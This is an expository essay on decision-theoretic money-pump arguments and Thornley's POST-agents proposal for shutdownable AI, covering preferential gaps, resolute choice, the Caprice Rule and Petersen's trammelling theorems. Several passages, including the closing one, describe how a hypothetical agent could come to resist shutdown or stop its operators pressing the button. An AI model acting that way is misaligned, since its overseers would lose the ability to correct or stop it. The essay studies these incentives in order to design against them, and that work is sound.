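Decision-Tree Separability implies that swapping B for A− is not irrational, since the agent doesn't prefer B to A− and has already given up A. Rational Decomposition then implies that the mistake was swapping A for B. This fits with what the agent would regret, since in the first swap it gave up something better than what it ended up with. Future-Choice Independence implies that this swap was a mistake even if the agent goes on to keep B. Gustafsson concludes that a rational agent never gives up an option for a choice in which it might pick a soured version of that option.

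This precaution rule protects the agent from the souring pump, but it doesn't always help. In a set-up from the economist Peter Hammond, the agent first picks one of two pairs, either B and A− or A and a soured version of B, and then picks an option from that pair. Whichever pair it picks, it might end up with a soured version of something it could have had, and an agent that chooses by tossing a coin will do so half the time.

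Gustafsson's *Precaution Money Pump* makes the loss certain. Here, A−− is a one-timestep life with 3 paperclips, and B− is a two-timestep life with 6. The agent starts with A and gets up to four offers, which stop once it accepts one. If it refuses them all, it keeps A.

| Offer | The agent can swap A for | What a cautious agent would do |
|---|---|---|
| First | A− (4 paperclips, one timestep) | accept |
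| Second | A−− (3 paperclips, one timestep) | either |
| Third | B (7 paperclips, two timesteps) | accept |
| Fourth | B− (6 paperclips, two timesteps) | either |

The agent again reasons backwards from the last offer. At the fourth offer, it has a gap between A and B−, so it might choose either. Refusing B at the third offer might therefore lead to B−, which is worse than B, and cannot lead to anything better than B, so the agent would accept B. The second offer is then a choice between A−− and B, and the agent has a gap between these too. Refusing the first offer might therefore lead to A−−, which is worse than A−, and cannot lead to anything the agent prefers to A−, so it accepts A−. It makes 4 paperclips when it could have made 5 by refusing everything, and this time the precaution rule required the loss. If the agent's gaps also persist despite small differences in money, Gustafsson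 can add more rounds at the start until the agent pays a large sum to make the exploiter go away.

A less cautious agent does better here. Suppose it ignores what comes later and tosses a coin whenever it lacks a preference. It refuses A− and A−−, since it prefers A to both. It then takes B half the time, keeps A a quarter of the time, and takes B− a quarter of the time. Only B− is dominated, so this agent suffers a loss a quarter of the time, while the cautious agent suffers one every time. An agent that follows the status-quo rule keeps A and loses nothing.

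The cautious agent gives up a paperclip at the first offer to guard against its own choice at the second. This makes some sense if it really will toss a coin at the second offer, but it is unnecessary if the agent can decide now what it will do then. Gustafsson considers an agent that is certain it will break ties in favour of B. He denies that this certainty makes any difference, because none of his premises concern what the agent expects to do. He grants that it would make a difference if departing from the tie-breaking rule were itself irrational. But that would conflict with Decision-Tree Separability, so the argument depends mostly on that principle.

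### Whether a permitted loss shows that the preferences are at fault

The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz questions Rational Decomposition instead. He treats an agent with gaps as undecided between several complete rankings. On one ranking, B is better than A, which is better than A−, while on another, A is better than A−, which is better than B. Swapping A for B is then fine on the first ranking, and swapping B for A− is fine on the second. But doing both leaves the agent with A− instead of A, which is worse on both rankings. So a sequence of choices can be irrational even though no single choice in it is.

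Gustafsson replies that this relies on the agent being short-sighted. It could instead be confident, but wrong, that it will keep B. Even then, he argues, the irrationality of the whole sequence can't guide the agent's choice at any particular moment. That seems right if the agent can consider only the options still available. But an agent that remembers turning down A can use that memory to guide its choice when someone offers it A−. Gustafsson has to call that memory irrelevant, which again assumes Decision-Tree Separability.

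Thornley rejects the principle, at least as a prediction about advanced artificial agents. Because the souring pump is non-forcing, an agent can avoid the loss without changing its preferences or acting against them, for instance by refusing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. If two agents have the same preferences and only one loses a paperclip, the loss must come at least partly from how that agent chooses, so it doesn't prove that the preferences are irrational.

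In an online reply to Thornley, Gustafsson objects that an agent that already has B has no reason to rule out A−, because none of the remaining options dominates A− and it should not matter that the agent could once have had A. He adds that avoiding money pumps can't be the whole case for Thornley's policy, since an agent with complete preferences would avoid them equally well. He also doesn't see why letting past options affect choices should be more acceptable for an artificial agent than for a person.

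Gustafsson's objection to using past options does little to weaken the POST-Agents Proposal, because it concerns what is rational, while the proposal depends on what trained agents will do. An agent that takes account of what it has turned down might be irrational by his standards and still work well. Another of his principles, that rational preferences must not lead to trouble in any possible situation, however unlikely, also does little to weaken the proposal, because a developer will care a good deal about how likely the situation is.

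The argument for complete preferences is harder to dismiss. The money pumps show that an agent does badly if it has preferential gaps and chooses one step at a time. Removing either feature would solve the problem, and the pumps give no more reason to change how the agent chooses than to close its gaps.

### What the agent loses

In the souring pump, the agent loses one paperclip but becomes no more inclined to stay switched on. It still has no preference between A− and B, or between any other lives of different lengths. If the agent is misaligned and values paperclips nobody else wants, the loss hardly matters to anyone. If it values money in its user's bank account, the user bears the loss, and developers have an ordinary commercial reason to prevent it.

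A deployed agent would also rarely face the pump in this form. By Thornley's reasoning, it always assigns some probability to every possible lifespan, so nobody could offer it a life certain to last one timestep. But an agent that satisfies only Neutrality can face the same problem with same-length lotteries. Suppose lottery P gives 5 paperclips whether the agent's life is short or long, Q gives 3 if it is short and 9 if it is long, and P− gives 4 either way. Neutrality requires the agent to prefer P to P−, but it doesn't settle the choice between P and Q, or between Q and P−. If nothing else settles those choices, the agent could swap P for Q and then Q for P−.

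Under the stronger condition, Neutrality+, the agent adds up the paperclips at each length. If paperclips count equally at both lengths, P scores 10, Q scores 12 and P− scores 8, so the agent takes Q and keeps it. Thornley therefore describes POST-agents' preferences as complete in deployment, although the agents still have preferential gaps between lives of different lengths.

The danger to shutdown is that those gaps might close. If the paperclip agent still chose one step at a time but ranked all its possible lives by total paperclips, it would take B in both of the original pumps and keep it. It would never follow a dominated plan, but it would have a reason to resist shutdown. If it instead ranked every one-timestep life above every two-timestep life, it would keep A in the souring pump and go through B to reach A+ in the sweetening pump. It would again avoid dominated plans, but it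 would have a reason to get itself shut down as soon as possible.

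## Planning ahead: rules that avoid the loss and keep the gaps

An agent with preferential gaps can lose out in the souring and sweetening pumps because it decides about each offer separately. It could instead decide at the start how to respond to every offer, and then keep to that decision. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended this approach, called *resolute choice*, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). In a later chapter, *Connections*, he presents it as the solution to the problem of how an agent that doesn't evaluate options by expected utility can stay consistent from one choice to the next.

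An agent that makes a plan can still lose if it reconsiders the plan at every step. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson describes a *naive* chooser, who picks an acceptable plan without considering whether she will later depart from it. Suppose the paperclip agent chooses this way in the souring pump, where it can end up with A (5 paperclips in one timestep), B (7 in two timesteps) or A− (4 in one timestep). It rejects the plan that leads to A− because A is better, and plans to get B instead. But by the time someone offers to swap B for A−, the agent can no longer get A. Since it has a gap between B and A−, A− is now acceptable, and the naive agent may take it. A resolute agent refuses the swap because its plan was to keep B.

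### The Caprice Rule

An agent also needs a way to tell good plans from bad ones. Thornley suggested one in an online discussion of *Why Not Subagents?*, in which John Wentworth and David Lorell (2023) argue that agents with gaps have an incentive to close them. He calls it the *Caprice Rule*, after a similar rule that the philosopher Brian Weatherson proposed for agents with several probability functions. It has two parts:

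- Never follow a sequence of choices if another available sequence has a result that ranks at least as high on each of the agent's utility functions, and higher on at least one.
- Choose arbitrarily among the sequences that remain.

The paperclip agent's utility functions can be the two scores from the previous section, one for each length of life. The first part of the rule then excludes a plan if another plan's result Pareto-dominates its result.

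| Set-up | Possible results | Results the rule excludes | Results it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souring pump | A, B, A− | A− | A, B |
| Sweetening pump | A, B, A+ | A | B, A+ |
| Hammond's two pairs | A, B, A−, B− | A−, B− | A, B |
| Precaution Money Pump | A, A−, A−−, B, B− | A−, A−−, B− | A, B |

In the souring pump, the agent either keeps A or swaps it for B and then refuses A−. In the sweetening pump, it always accepts B, and then either keeps B or trades it for A+. In the Precaution Money Pump, it no longer has to guard against its own later choices by giving up a paperclip at the first offer, because it can rely on itself to refuse A−−.

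Two simpler policies follow from the rule. The agent never settles for anything worse than an option it has turned down, which protects it from the souring pump. It also never settles for anything worse than an option it will be able to get later, which protects it from the sweetening pump. Neither policy creates a preference between A and B. If the agent starts with B and its only offer is to swap B for A−, it will still choose at random.

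### Breaking ties and acting against preferences

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley proves that an agent can always follow the policy of never choosing an option it likes less than one it already turned down, without acting against a preference. He assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive, that it knows which offers are coming, and that it can reason backwards from its later choices to its earlier ones.

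Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between X and Y. If X is worse than A, the policy rules it out. This would force the agent to act against a preference only if Y were worse than X. But then, by transitivity, Y would also be worse than A. An agent that looks ahead never reaches this situation, because it would have kept A rather than face two worse options.

Resolute choice requires more of an agent with cyclic preferences than of the paperclip agent, whose plan only has to choose between options when it prefers neither. The agent who prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X gives up X for the slightly worse X− because she foresees her later choices. She could avoid this loss by planning to refuse every offer and keep X, but at the last offer she would have to act against her preference for Z over X.

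Gustafsson identifies six versions of resolute choice and thinks none of them answers money-pump arguments. He considers an agent irrational if it follows its plan against its preferences, because those preferences should already cover everything it cares about. If the agent instead changes its preferences to fit the plan, he says the argument has succeeded, because the agent had to give up its original preferences. Changing preferences would also be dangerous in a POST-agent, because it could close the gaps that keep the agent from resisting shutdown.

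The Caprice Rule needs only what Gustafsson calls the *Conservative Approach*, under which an agent follows its plan unless it prefers not to. He grants that this approach would block the Precaution Money Pump if rationality required it, but he denies that rationality requires it.

### Whether the past should matter

Suppose an agent in the Precaution Money Pump plans to refuse every offer and keep A. The fourth offer lets it swap A for B−, and it has a preferential gap between the two. When it made the plan, the only reason to avoid ending up with B− was that it could get B instead. It can no longer get B, so Gustafsson sees nothing irrational about taking B− now. Taking B− would make the earlier refusal of B look like a mistake, but he thinks the lost chance is a sunk cost.

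McClennen held that an agent must be able to defend its plan both when it makes the plan and when the time comes to act. According to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, his defence is that coordinating choices over time saves resources that the agent values at both times. When the paperclip agent reaches the second offer of the souring pump, it still prefers 5 paperclips to 4 in a one-timestep life. But refusing A− won't bring back the 5 paperclips, so the reason to refuse applies only to the plan as a whole.

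Thornley leaves that dispute aside. He uses decision theory to design and train agents, an approach he calls "constructive decision theory". He argues that for this purpose it matters only whether an agent can make a plan and stick to it, which one clearly can. But showing that such an agent is possible doesn't show that training will produce one. Unlike a utility maximiser, an agent that follows the Caprice Rule must learn to keep track of how it reached the choice between B and A−, and treat the choice differently depending on that.

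### When the agent doesn't know which offers will come

Wentworth's objection is more practical. He accepts that an agent can think about the future, but the Caprice Rule seems to require it to know in advance which trades it will be able to make. In his example, two people share a pizza and can swap mushroom for anchovy, but they don't know whether anyone will later offer them pepperoni for the anchovy. More generally, he thinks small decision trees are a poor model of the real world, and that rules like this one mostly rely on the model's flaws.

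Thornley replies by adding chance to the tree. Suppose the paperclip agent can keep A or swap it for B. If it takes B, there is a 50% chance that someone will offer to swap B for A+. The agent can decide now how it would respond. Let *p* be the probability that it would accept. Taking B is then a lottery that gives A+ with probability 0.5*p* and B with probability 1 − 0.5*p*. The agent compares this lottery with A and takes whichever it prefers. If it has no preference, it may take either.

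The paperclip agent's scores for A are 5 for one-timestep lives and 0 for two-timestep lives. The lottery's expected scores are 0.5*p* × 6 and (1 − 0.5*p*) × 7, which are 3 and 3.5 even if the agent is sure to accept A+ (*p* = 1). A scores higher for one-timestep lives and the lottery scores higher for two-timestep lives, so the Caprice Rule allows both.

The same method works for larger trees. The agent starts with the last choices it might face, works out what it would do at each, and uses the chances of reaching them to turn its earlier options into lotteries. Its estimates may be wrong, or it may fail to foresee an offer, but Thornley argues that such mistakes give it no reason to change its preferences. If it knows a better option is available, it won't choose a worse one, and if it doesn't know, it isn't aware of having lost anything. He compares such a mistake to failing to buy a lottery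 ticket that would have won.

This seems to answer Wentworth's objection as far as the agent's own reasoning goes. Agents with complete preferences also have trouble with offers they don't foresee. One that ranked A just above B would also keep A if it didn't foresee the offer of A+. But a training process that rewards results could still penalise a loss the agent couldn't have foreseen.

### What makes a plan dominated

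Another commenter was not satisfied with the 50-50 case. Suppose the agent keeps A instead of taking B. If the offer of A+ would have come, the agent has A when it could have had A+. If the offer would not have come, it has A when it could have had B, and it has no preference between those. Taking B, and then A+ if possible, is therefore better in one case and worse in neither. The commenter concluded that keeping A is dominated, so the agent should always take B.

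Under Thornley's definition, a plan is dominated only if the agent prefers the lottery that another plan leads to. The commenter thought this was too permissive, because if an agent with preferences between final outcomes can have any preferences it likes between lotteries, nothing constrains what it does along the way. Thornley replied that the agent's preferences between lotteries do depend on their final outcomes and their probabilities.

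He distinguishes two relations between lotteries. In both definitions, a *state* is one way that all the relevant chance events could turn out.

- *Statewise dominance*: in every state, the agent prefers the outcome of X to the outcome of Y or is indifferent between them, and in at least one state it prefers the outcome of X.
- *Statewise pseudodominance*: the same, except that in some states the agent may have a preferential gap between the two outcomes.

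Thornley expects advanced agents to prefer a lottery to any other that it statewise-dominates, because otherwise they would be giving something up for nothing. But the lottery of A+ and B only pseudodominates A. In the state where the agent gets B, it gives up something it cares about that A would have provided.

To show why this matters, Thornley imagines someone who cares about love and money and is choosing between careers. Her exchange rate between love and money is imprecise, ranging from weights of 0.4 on love and 0.6 on money to 0.6 on love and 0.4 on money. She prefers one option to another if it scores higher at both extremes, and has a gap between them if each scores higher at one extreme. The last row of the table is the 50-50 lottery with *p* = 0.2, which gives a 10% chance of A+ and a 90% chance of B.

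| Option | Love | Money | Score with love at 0.4 | Score with love at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| A+ | 0 | 11 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Lottery | 9 | 1.1 | 4.26 | 5.84 |

She prefers A+ to A and has a gap between B and each of them. The lottery pseudodominates A, because neither of its outcomes is worse than A and one is better. But if money has the greater weight, A scores 6 and the lottery only 4.26. (Thornley's comment gives the lottery's money score as 0.11, but the error doesn't affect the result.) It would be odd to insist that she prefer a lottery that will probably leave her with no money, just because it offers a small chance of slightly more than A.

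The chance of a later offer also matters in this example. If she would certainly accept A+, the lottery scores higher than A at both extremes once that chance exceeds about 77%, so the Caprice Rule would require her to take B. Below that point, it would let her keep A.

The commenter replied that any agent with limited precision will have small gaps like these, and that a version that could weigh love against money more precisely would do better by the agent's own standards. Thornley agreed that some agents may have gaps only because they haven't worked out how to fill them. But for other agents there may be no correct way to do that, and the question is whether money pumps would push them to fill their gaps anyway. POST-agents would be in the second group, since their designers want them to have gaps.

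### Whether the stronger principle leads to cycles

The commenter's principle is that an agent should prefer a lottery to any other that it pseudodominates. Thornley objects that this would make preferences cyclic. The commenter suspected that Thornley got the cycle only by pairing states with outcomes differently from one comparison to the next. We can check by writing out Thornley's example with the states held fixed. B− and B+ are two-timestep lives with 6 and 8 paperclips respectively.

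| Option | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| B for certain | 7 paperclips, two timesteps | 7 paperclips, two timesteps |
| B− or A+ | 6 paperclips, two timesteps | 6 paperclips, one timestep |
| A for certain | 5 paperclips, one timestep | 5 paperclips, one timestep |
| A− or B+ | 4 paperclips, one timestep | 8 paperclips, two timesteps |

Each option pseudodominates the one below it. In one state it gives more paperclips in a life of the same length, and in the other state the two lives differ in length. The bottom option pseudodominates the top one in the same way, with 8 paperclips against 7 in State 2. So the preferences form a cycle with the states held fixed. If someone offered the agent all four options at once, a ban on pseudodominated choices would rule out all of them.

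In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) call the same principle Strict Statewise Maximality and reach the same result with three equally likely states. Their first gamble gives A+, B and A in states 1, 2 and 3. The second gives A, A+ and B, and the third gives B, A and A+. Each pseudodominates the next, and the third pseudodominates the first. But all three give the same chance of each outcome, so an agent that ranked them would be responding only to which outcome occurs in which state.

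These cycles are strong evidence against the commenter's principle. Anyone who keeps it has to accept cyclic preferences, which a forcing money pump can exploit, to avoid a loss that may never happen. Francis and Gustafsson note that the best money pumps against cyclic preferences need fewer assumptions than those against gaps, so someone can reject cycles because of these pumps without having to reject gaps.

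### Opaque sweetening

In 2010, the philosopher Caspar Hare discussed a closely related problem raised by cases known as *opaque sweetening*. In these cases, an agent chooses between two gambles on a fair coin.

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Unsweetened | A | B |
| Flipped and sweetened | B+ | A+ |

*Stochastic Dominance* requires an agent to prefer one gamble to another if, for every possible outcome, the first gives at least as high a chance of something at least that good, and for some outcome a higher chance. The agent must therefore prefer the flipped and sweetened gamble to the original, because it gives the same odds of better versions of A and B. *Statewise Maximality* lets the agent lack this preference, because it has a preferential gap between B+ and A if the coin lands heads, and between A+ and B if it lands tails.

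Francis and Gustafsson argue that if preferential gaps are rational at all, which they doubt, then Stochastic Dominance is right about these cases and Statewise Maximality is wrong. They first challenge the idea that an agent may lack a preference for the sweetened gamble because it would lack one if it knew how the coin had landed. Someone who can bet on heads, bet on tails, or not bet would prefer one of the bets to not betting if she knew how the coin had landed, but this doesn't show that she should bet before she knows.

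They also reject the idea that Statewise Maximality follows from caring only about final outcomes. Suppose A is a career as a lawyer, which pays better, and B is a career as a poet, which is more fulfilling. The sweetened versions each pay a dollar more. The two gambles offer the same chance of each career, but the sweetened gamble pays a dollar more for each career, so on average it is just as fulfilling and pays more. Someone who cares about pay and fulfilment therefore has a reason to prefer it, even though she has no overall preference between the careers.

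Their main argument begins with a choice between gambles that give an apple on one side of a coin and poison on the other. It surely doesn't matter which side gives the apple, and the same is true of an orange and poison. Francis and Gustafsson show that it can't matter for an apple and an orange either, even if the agent has a gap between them. They use three equally likely states and swap two outcomes at a time:

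| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | apple | orange | poison |
| Second | poison | orange | apple |
| Third | orange | poison | apple |
| Fourth | orange | apple | poison |

Each step swaps poison with one of the fruits and leaves the remaining state alone. The *Sure-Thing Principle* lets the agent ignore states in which two gambles have the same outcome, so it is indifferent at each step. By transitivity, it is also indifferent between the first and fourth gambles. These differ only in which of the first two states gives the apple and which the orange, so the agent doesn't mind swapping the fruits. For the same reason, it doesn't mind swapping A and B in the unsweetened gamble, which gives it B on heads and A on tails. The sweetened gamble is better than this whether the coin lands heads or tails, so the agent must prefer it.

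A neutral POST-agent reaches the same verdict more directly. If A and A+ are one-timestep lives and B and B+ are two-timestep lives, both gambles give each length a 50% chance. The sweetened gamble is better at each length, so Neutrality requires the agent to choose it. It doesn't matter which side of the coin produces which length, because under Neutrality, outcomes are compared by length of life.

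Stochastic Dominance doesn't support the commenter's view of the 50-50 case, though. Keeping A guarantees the agent something at least as good as A, while the lottery of A+ and B gives it at most a 50% chance of that, so the lottery doesn't stochastically dominate A. An agent can accept Stochastic Dominance, prefer the sweetened gamble, and still be willing to keep A when it doesn't know whether it will be offered A+.

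Francis and Gustafsson give Thornley less support on Negative Dominance, a condition he uses to derive POSL. Under this condition, an agent prefers one lottery to another only if it prefers some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. They compare a job that pays $160,000 a year with 35 days of holiday to a "mystery" package with equal chances of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. Someone might have no preference between the plain job and either of the mystery outcomes. But the mystery package averages only $150,000 and 30 days, so she could reasonably prefer the plain job, which would violate Negative Dominance.

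This looks like a good counterexample to Negative Dominance as a general requirement of rationality. It is less of a problem for POSL, because the POST-agent's gaps don't come from a trade-off between goods like salary and holiday. If the agent treats paperclips in short lives and paperclips in long lives as separate goods, a lottery over only short lives can't provide more of both than a lottery over only long lives, so the agent can lack a preference between the two lotteries even without Negative Dominance.

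### What the planner has to know

An agent can follow the Caprice Rule without knowing which offers will come. It needs to estimate how likely the offers are, predict how it would respond to each, and compare the resulting lotteries. Any agent that looks ahead under uncertainty needs to do much the same. The Caprice Rule also requires the agent to remember its plan, or at least the options it has turned down.

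An agent can refuse A− in the souring pump even if it didn't foresee the offer, as long as it remembers turning down A. In the sweetening pump, it has to foresee the offer of A+ before it makes a choice that rules A+ out. An agent with a good memory and poor foresight would therefore miss some improvements, but it could still refuse a swap to something worse than an option it had turned down.

Surprises can also make the simpler policies too strict. Suppose the agent swaps A for B, then loses B in an accident and can choose only between A− and A−−. Both are worse than A, so a rule against ever accepting less than A would forbid both. Thornley's proof avoids this by assuming that the agent knows what it will be offered. Without that assumption, the agent needs a fallback, and the obvious one is to take the best remaining option, here A−.

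Chance events can cause trouble even when the agent foresees them. Suppose that after taking B, it will get an offer of either A+ or A−, with equal probability. If it plans to accept either one, it will make 6 or 4 paperclips in a one-timestep life, averaging 5, the same as if it kept A. If it ranks one-timestep lotteries by their average number of paperclips, the Caprice Rule allows this plan. But the simpler policy would stop it from accepting A− after turning down A. When chance is involved, the agent therefore has to judge whole plans by their lotteries and remember which plan it chose.

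A deployed POST-agent that satisfied Neutrality+ would have fewer ties to break, but it would also need to be resolute because of a separate conflict with the Independence axiom. If it satisfied only Neutrality, each option it turned down could limit what it would accept later. Over a long series of choices, these limits might make it behave as if it had no preferential gaps. Petersen has tried to rule this out with several theorems.

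## Does avoiding losses amount to having complete preferences?

An agent that follows the Caprice Rule and takes B in the souring pump always refuses A−, just as it would if it preferred B, even though it has a preferential gap between B and A−. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, uses *trammelling* to mean the accumulation of such refusals until the agent acts as if its preferences were complete. He proposes a choice rule, proves that agents who follow it avoid dominated results, and asks how far the rule trammels them.

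### Consistency without transitivity

Most arguments about money pumps assume that preferences are transitive. Petersen starts from a weaker condition, which he takes from Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. Bradley imagines a teacher who knows only roughly how good her students are:

| Student | Maths score | English score |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
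| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

If two students' ranges overlap in a subject, the teacher treats them as level in that subject. Ann is clearly better than Bob at maths and level with him in English, so the teacher ranks Ann above Bob. Carol is clearly better than Bob at maths but clearly worse at English, so the teacher ranks them equally. Ann's and Carol's ranges overlap in both subjects, and the teacher doesn't rank them against each other.

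Transitivity would require her to rank Ann above Carol, because Ann is above Bob and Bob is equal to Carol. Bradley thinks she may draw that conclusion but doesn't have to. But she can't rank Carol above Ann or equal to her, since her ranking would then run in a circle. Preferences are *Suzumura consistent*, after the economist Kotaro Suzumura, if they contain no such circle, meaning no chain of preferences and indifferences that includes at least one preference and leads back to its starting point. All transitive preferences meet this condition. An agent that meets it could fill in its gaps to reach complete and transitive preferences without reversing any preference it already has.

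Suppose the teacher has one prize to give. Under Maximality, she rules out a student only if she prefers another student, so she rules out Bob and may choose Ann or Carol. Bradley objects that Carol could then win even though the teacher ranks her equal to Bob, who couldn't. His own rule, *Strong Maximality*, removes every option that the agent likes less than another available one. It then removes any option that the agent ranks equal to a removed one, and repeats this until nothing more can be removed. Here it removes Bob and then Carol, which leaves Ann. Bradley proves that, for finite sets of options, Strong Maximality always leaves at least one option if and only if the agent's preferences are Suzumura consistent.

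If preferences are transitive, Maximality and Strong Maximality permit the same choices. So for the paperclip agent, Strong Maximality only rules out choosing a life when a better one of the same length is available.

### A rule that looks back

An agent that applies Strong Maximality one step at a time can still lose in the souring pump. Petersen's *Dynamic Strong Maximality* (DSM) adds a second test. The agent may follow a plan only if:

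- the plan is strongly maximal among the plans still available;
- no other plan that passes the first test was more choiceworthy at an earlier point, in the sense of being acceptable when this one wasn't.

At the start of the souring pump, A and B are acceptable, but A− isn't because A is better. When the agent has B and is offered A−, both options pass the first test. The agent keeps B because B was acceptable at the start and A− wasn't. In the sweetening pump, A is unacceptable from the start because the agent could get A+ instead. The agent takes B, and may then keep it or swap it for A+.

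These are the results the Caprice Rule allows, but the agent can get them without binding itself to a plan. It can plan afresh at every step, as long as it remembers what was acceptable earlier. DSM also never makes the agent act against a preference, because the second test only breaks ties among plans that have passed the first. But DSM is still open to Gustafsson's objection to letting lost options affect later choices.

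### What the theorems prove

Petersen calls an agent *unexploitable* if no forcing money pump works on it, and *opportunistic* if no non-forcing pump does either. Decision theorists disagree about how an agent should approach a series of choices, so Petersen proves separate results for different approaches. A *myopic* agent considers only its current choice. The naive agent, described earlier, makes plans but may depart from them. A *sophisticated* agent predicts its later choices and works backwards from them.

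| Proposition | Agent | Chance events | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Myopic, with Strong Maximality | None | No forcing pump works on it |
| 2 | Naive, with DSM | None | It never reaches a dominated result |
| 3 | Naive, with DSM | Probabilities don't depend on later plans | Its verdicts on plans never change |
| 4 | Sophisticated, with Strong Maximality | No restriction | It may miss a better result |
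| 5 | Sophisticated, with DSM | None | It never reaches a dominated result |
| 6 | Sophisticated, with DSM | No restriction | Its verdicts on plans never change |

Proposition 1 follows almost immediately from Suzumura consistency. In a forcing pump, a myopic agent prefers each option it accepts to the one it gives up, and it prefers what it started with to what it ends up with. Those preferences form a cycle, so a Suzumura-consistent agent can't have them.

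The argument for Proposition 2 uses a fact that Bradley proves for Strong Maximality, which is that removing options never makes an acceptable option unacceptable. Suppose the agent has followed an acceptable plan part of the way, so that it can still reach at least one result that was acceptable at the start. By Bradley's fact, any such result passes the first test at every step, and it passes the second because it was never unacceptable. A result that wasn't acceptable at the start may come to pass the first test, as A− does once A is no longer available, but it fails the second because the agent can still reach something that was acceptable at the start. So at every step, the acceptable results are exactly those that were acceptable at the start and that the agent can still reach. No result in the tree was better than the one the agent ends up with.

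Proposition 4 shows that foresight alone isn't enough to avoid losses. A sophisticated agent that expects a tie later on can't predict which option it will choose. Petersen has it use a procedure from Rabinowicz: it assumes each outcome of the tie in turn, solves the rest of the problem on that assumption, and then picks the best solution. This can still fail to prevent a loss under Strong Maximality because the agent compares options locally. When it compares only B and A−, it finds both acceptable, although A− would be unacceptable if the comparison also included A, as it does under DSM.

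For trees with chance events, Petersen assumes that the agent's preferences between plans stay the same as it moves through the tree, and that it values a plan by averaging over what the plan would lead to in each contingency. Unlike Proposition 6, Proposition 3 also requires that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. This requirement fails if, say, a trader makes an offer only when she predicts that the agent will accept it.

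None of these results depends on the size of the tree, which partly answers Wentworth's complaint that small decision trees are a poor model of the world. Petersen thinks *Why Not Subagents?* reaches the opposite conclusion only because its agents look just one step ahead and follow something like the status-quo rule.

A more serious limitation is that the theorems assume stable preferences. They show that an agent can avoid losses without closing its gaps, but because of this assumption they can't show that the gaps will stay open. It is also unclear whether the theorems apply to agents that satisfy Neutrality+, because such agents don't evaluate lotteries in the standard way.

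### What an agent may choose and what it does choose

Petersen's defence against the charge of trammelling relies on Bradley's distinction between the choices an agent's preferences permit, the choices they require, and the choice it makes. If someone takes a banana when she could have had an apple, we learn that her preferences permitted the banana, but not that they ruled out the apple.

As Petersen defines it, trammelling occurs when repeated choices shrink the set of options that the agent's preferences permit. In a passage written with Eric Chen, he argues that this never happens if the agent knows its decision tree, or at least has beliefs about all the forms the tree could take. They imagine a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, which are equally far away in different directions. Once the mule starts walking, its destination is predictable.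 But it picked its direction arbitrarily, as it was supposed to, and the walk hasn't given it a preference for one over the other. Similarly, an agent that has swapped A for B is sure to refuse A−, but A− wasn't acceptable before the swap either.

Petersen acknowledges that this is a conceptual argument, not a theorem. Seamus Bradley (not the Richard Bradley who proposed Strong Maximality) reaches a compatible conclusion in *Pick the sugar*, using a puzzle about choosing between a scuba holiday and a safari. He argues that agents with incomplete preferences can choose rationally over time, but that the link between preference and permission is more complicated than philosophers usually assume.

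### When new options appear

The argument about the mule doesn't work if the agent meets options it had never considered. Suppose the paperclip agent chooses B over A, and then someone unexpectedly offers to swap B for A−. Had the agent foreseen this offer, it would have ruled out A− from the beginning. But it faces the two choices separately, and its preferences alone permit either option each time. To avoid ending up with A− when it could have had A, it has to refuse the swap. Petersen accepts that this is trammelling, since the agent now reliably picks B over A− despite the gap between them, and does so only because it turned down A earlier.

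He extends DSM to these cases by joining the new part of the tree to the old and asking which results would have been acceptable in the combined tree. His theorems about surprises cover only trees without chance events. By Proposition 7, trammelling does not occur if the surprise only opens up new routes to results the agent already knew about. For example, an agent that has chosen B over A, and then finds that it can still swap B for A, may keep B or make the swap.

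If the surprise brings new results, Petersen also has to assume that preferences are transitive. Bradley's example of the teacher shows why. Suppose she first chooses between Ann and Carol and picks Carol. She then learns that she could give the prize to Bob instead, but no longer to Ann. In a choice among all three students, she would have had to pick Ann, so neither Bob nor Carol is acceptable. With transitive preferences, she would have picked Ann at the start. Thornley already assumes that POST-agents have transitive preferences, so his proposal needs no further assumption here.

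In the main theorem about new results, Petersen divides all possible results into *comparability classes*. The agent can compare two results exactly when they are in the same class. However the tree grows, the agent's choice stays arbitrary between at least as many results as there are classes. To prove this, Petersen takes the best result from each class. The agent can't have turned down anything better than any of these, so its past choices can't rule them out.

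Under POST, the comparability classes are the trajectory-lengths, as long as the agent can compare all lives of the same length. Consider an agent with nine possible lives, which produce these numbers of paperclips:

| Length | Worst life | Middle life | Best life |
|---|---|---|---|
| One timestep | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Two timesteps | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Three timesteps | 8 | 9 | 10 |

The agent starts with a preferential gap in all 27 pairs of lives with different lengths. It can choose freely among 6 paperclips in one timestep, 8 in two and 10 in three, whatever it has turned down. But if it has turned down the 6 and taken the 8, it will refuse to swap the 8 for a one-timestep life with 4 or 5.

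Petersen describes this theorem as an upper limit on trammelling. It guarantees that a minimum number of options escape trammelling, but that number is low. In the example, it guarantees a free choice in only 3 of the 27 pairs. An agent with complete preferences could match that by being indifferent between the three best lives and ranking all the others below them. With a different ranking, it could be indifferent in as many as 9 pairs. So the theorem alone doesn't show that a heavily trammelled agent behaves differently from one with complete preferences. But it shows that trammelling can't give the agent a general preference for long lives over short ones, because the best short life always remains acceptable.

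### Whether a gap settled at the start is still a gap

Wentworth's objection applies even when there are no surprises. He doesn't think it matters for shutdown whether an agent's preferences required a choice or only permitted it. As he understands DSM, the agent somehow picks one acceptable plan when it is first switched on, and from then on behaves like an agent with complete preferences that favour that plan. In his view the agent is still trammelled, with all the trammelling happening at the start, even if we can't predict which complete preferences it will imitate.

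He then applies this to the shutdown button. Suppose the agent has one acceptable plan in which people press the button and another in which they don't. It picks one and then makes sure that plan is carried out, if necessary by stopping its operators from changing the outcome, which a shutdownable agent shouldn't do.

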